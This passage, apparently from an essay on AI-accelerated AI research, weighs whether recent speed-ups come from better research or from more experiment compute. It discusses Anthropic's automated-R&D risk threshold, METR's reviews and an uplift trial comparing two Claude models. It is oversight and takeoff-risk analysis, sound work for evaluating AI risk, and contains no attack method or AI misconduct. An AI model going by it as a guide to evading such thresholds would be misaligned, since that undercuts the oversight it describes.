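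Still, Tadepalli has found a real gap in the public evidence, because ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. The published findings therefore don't show how much of the acceleration came from better research and how much from more experiments. An exact split may be impossible, since AI may help partly by making more experiments worth running. But the split matters a great deal for a takeoff on existing chips, because the part of the acceleration that came from extra experiment chips would stop when the company stopped adding them.

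Anthropic's safety policy depends on the same distinction. According to Cotra, one of its thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

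*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a compute limit slowing AI research soon. But Anthropic can keep adding chips during that year, so the finding provides little evidence about how far software could improve if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

### Measurements that could settle it

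Better data on how companies use their chips would help answer this question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs, and it gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Regular figures could show whether experiment compute grew faster during the past year, which a single snapshot can't. During METR's assessment, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

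Controlled experiments could measure the elasticity more directly. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

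That measures the gain from a better AI assistant on one small, well-defined task. If METR also varied how many chips each participant could use for experiments, it could see whether the better assistant still helped as much when chips were scarce. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity. Even then, someone would have to extrapolate from trials that use a few chips for a working day to a company with a million AI researchers.
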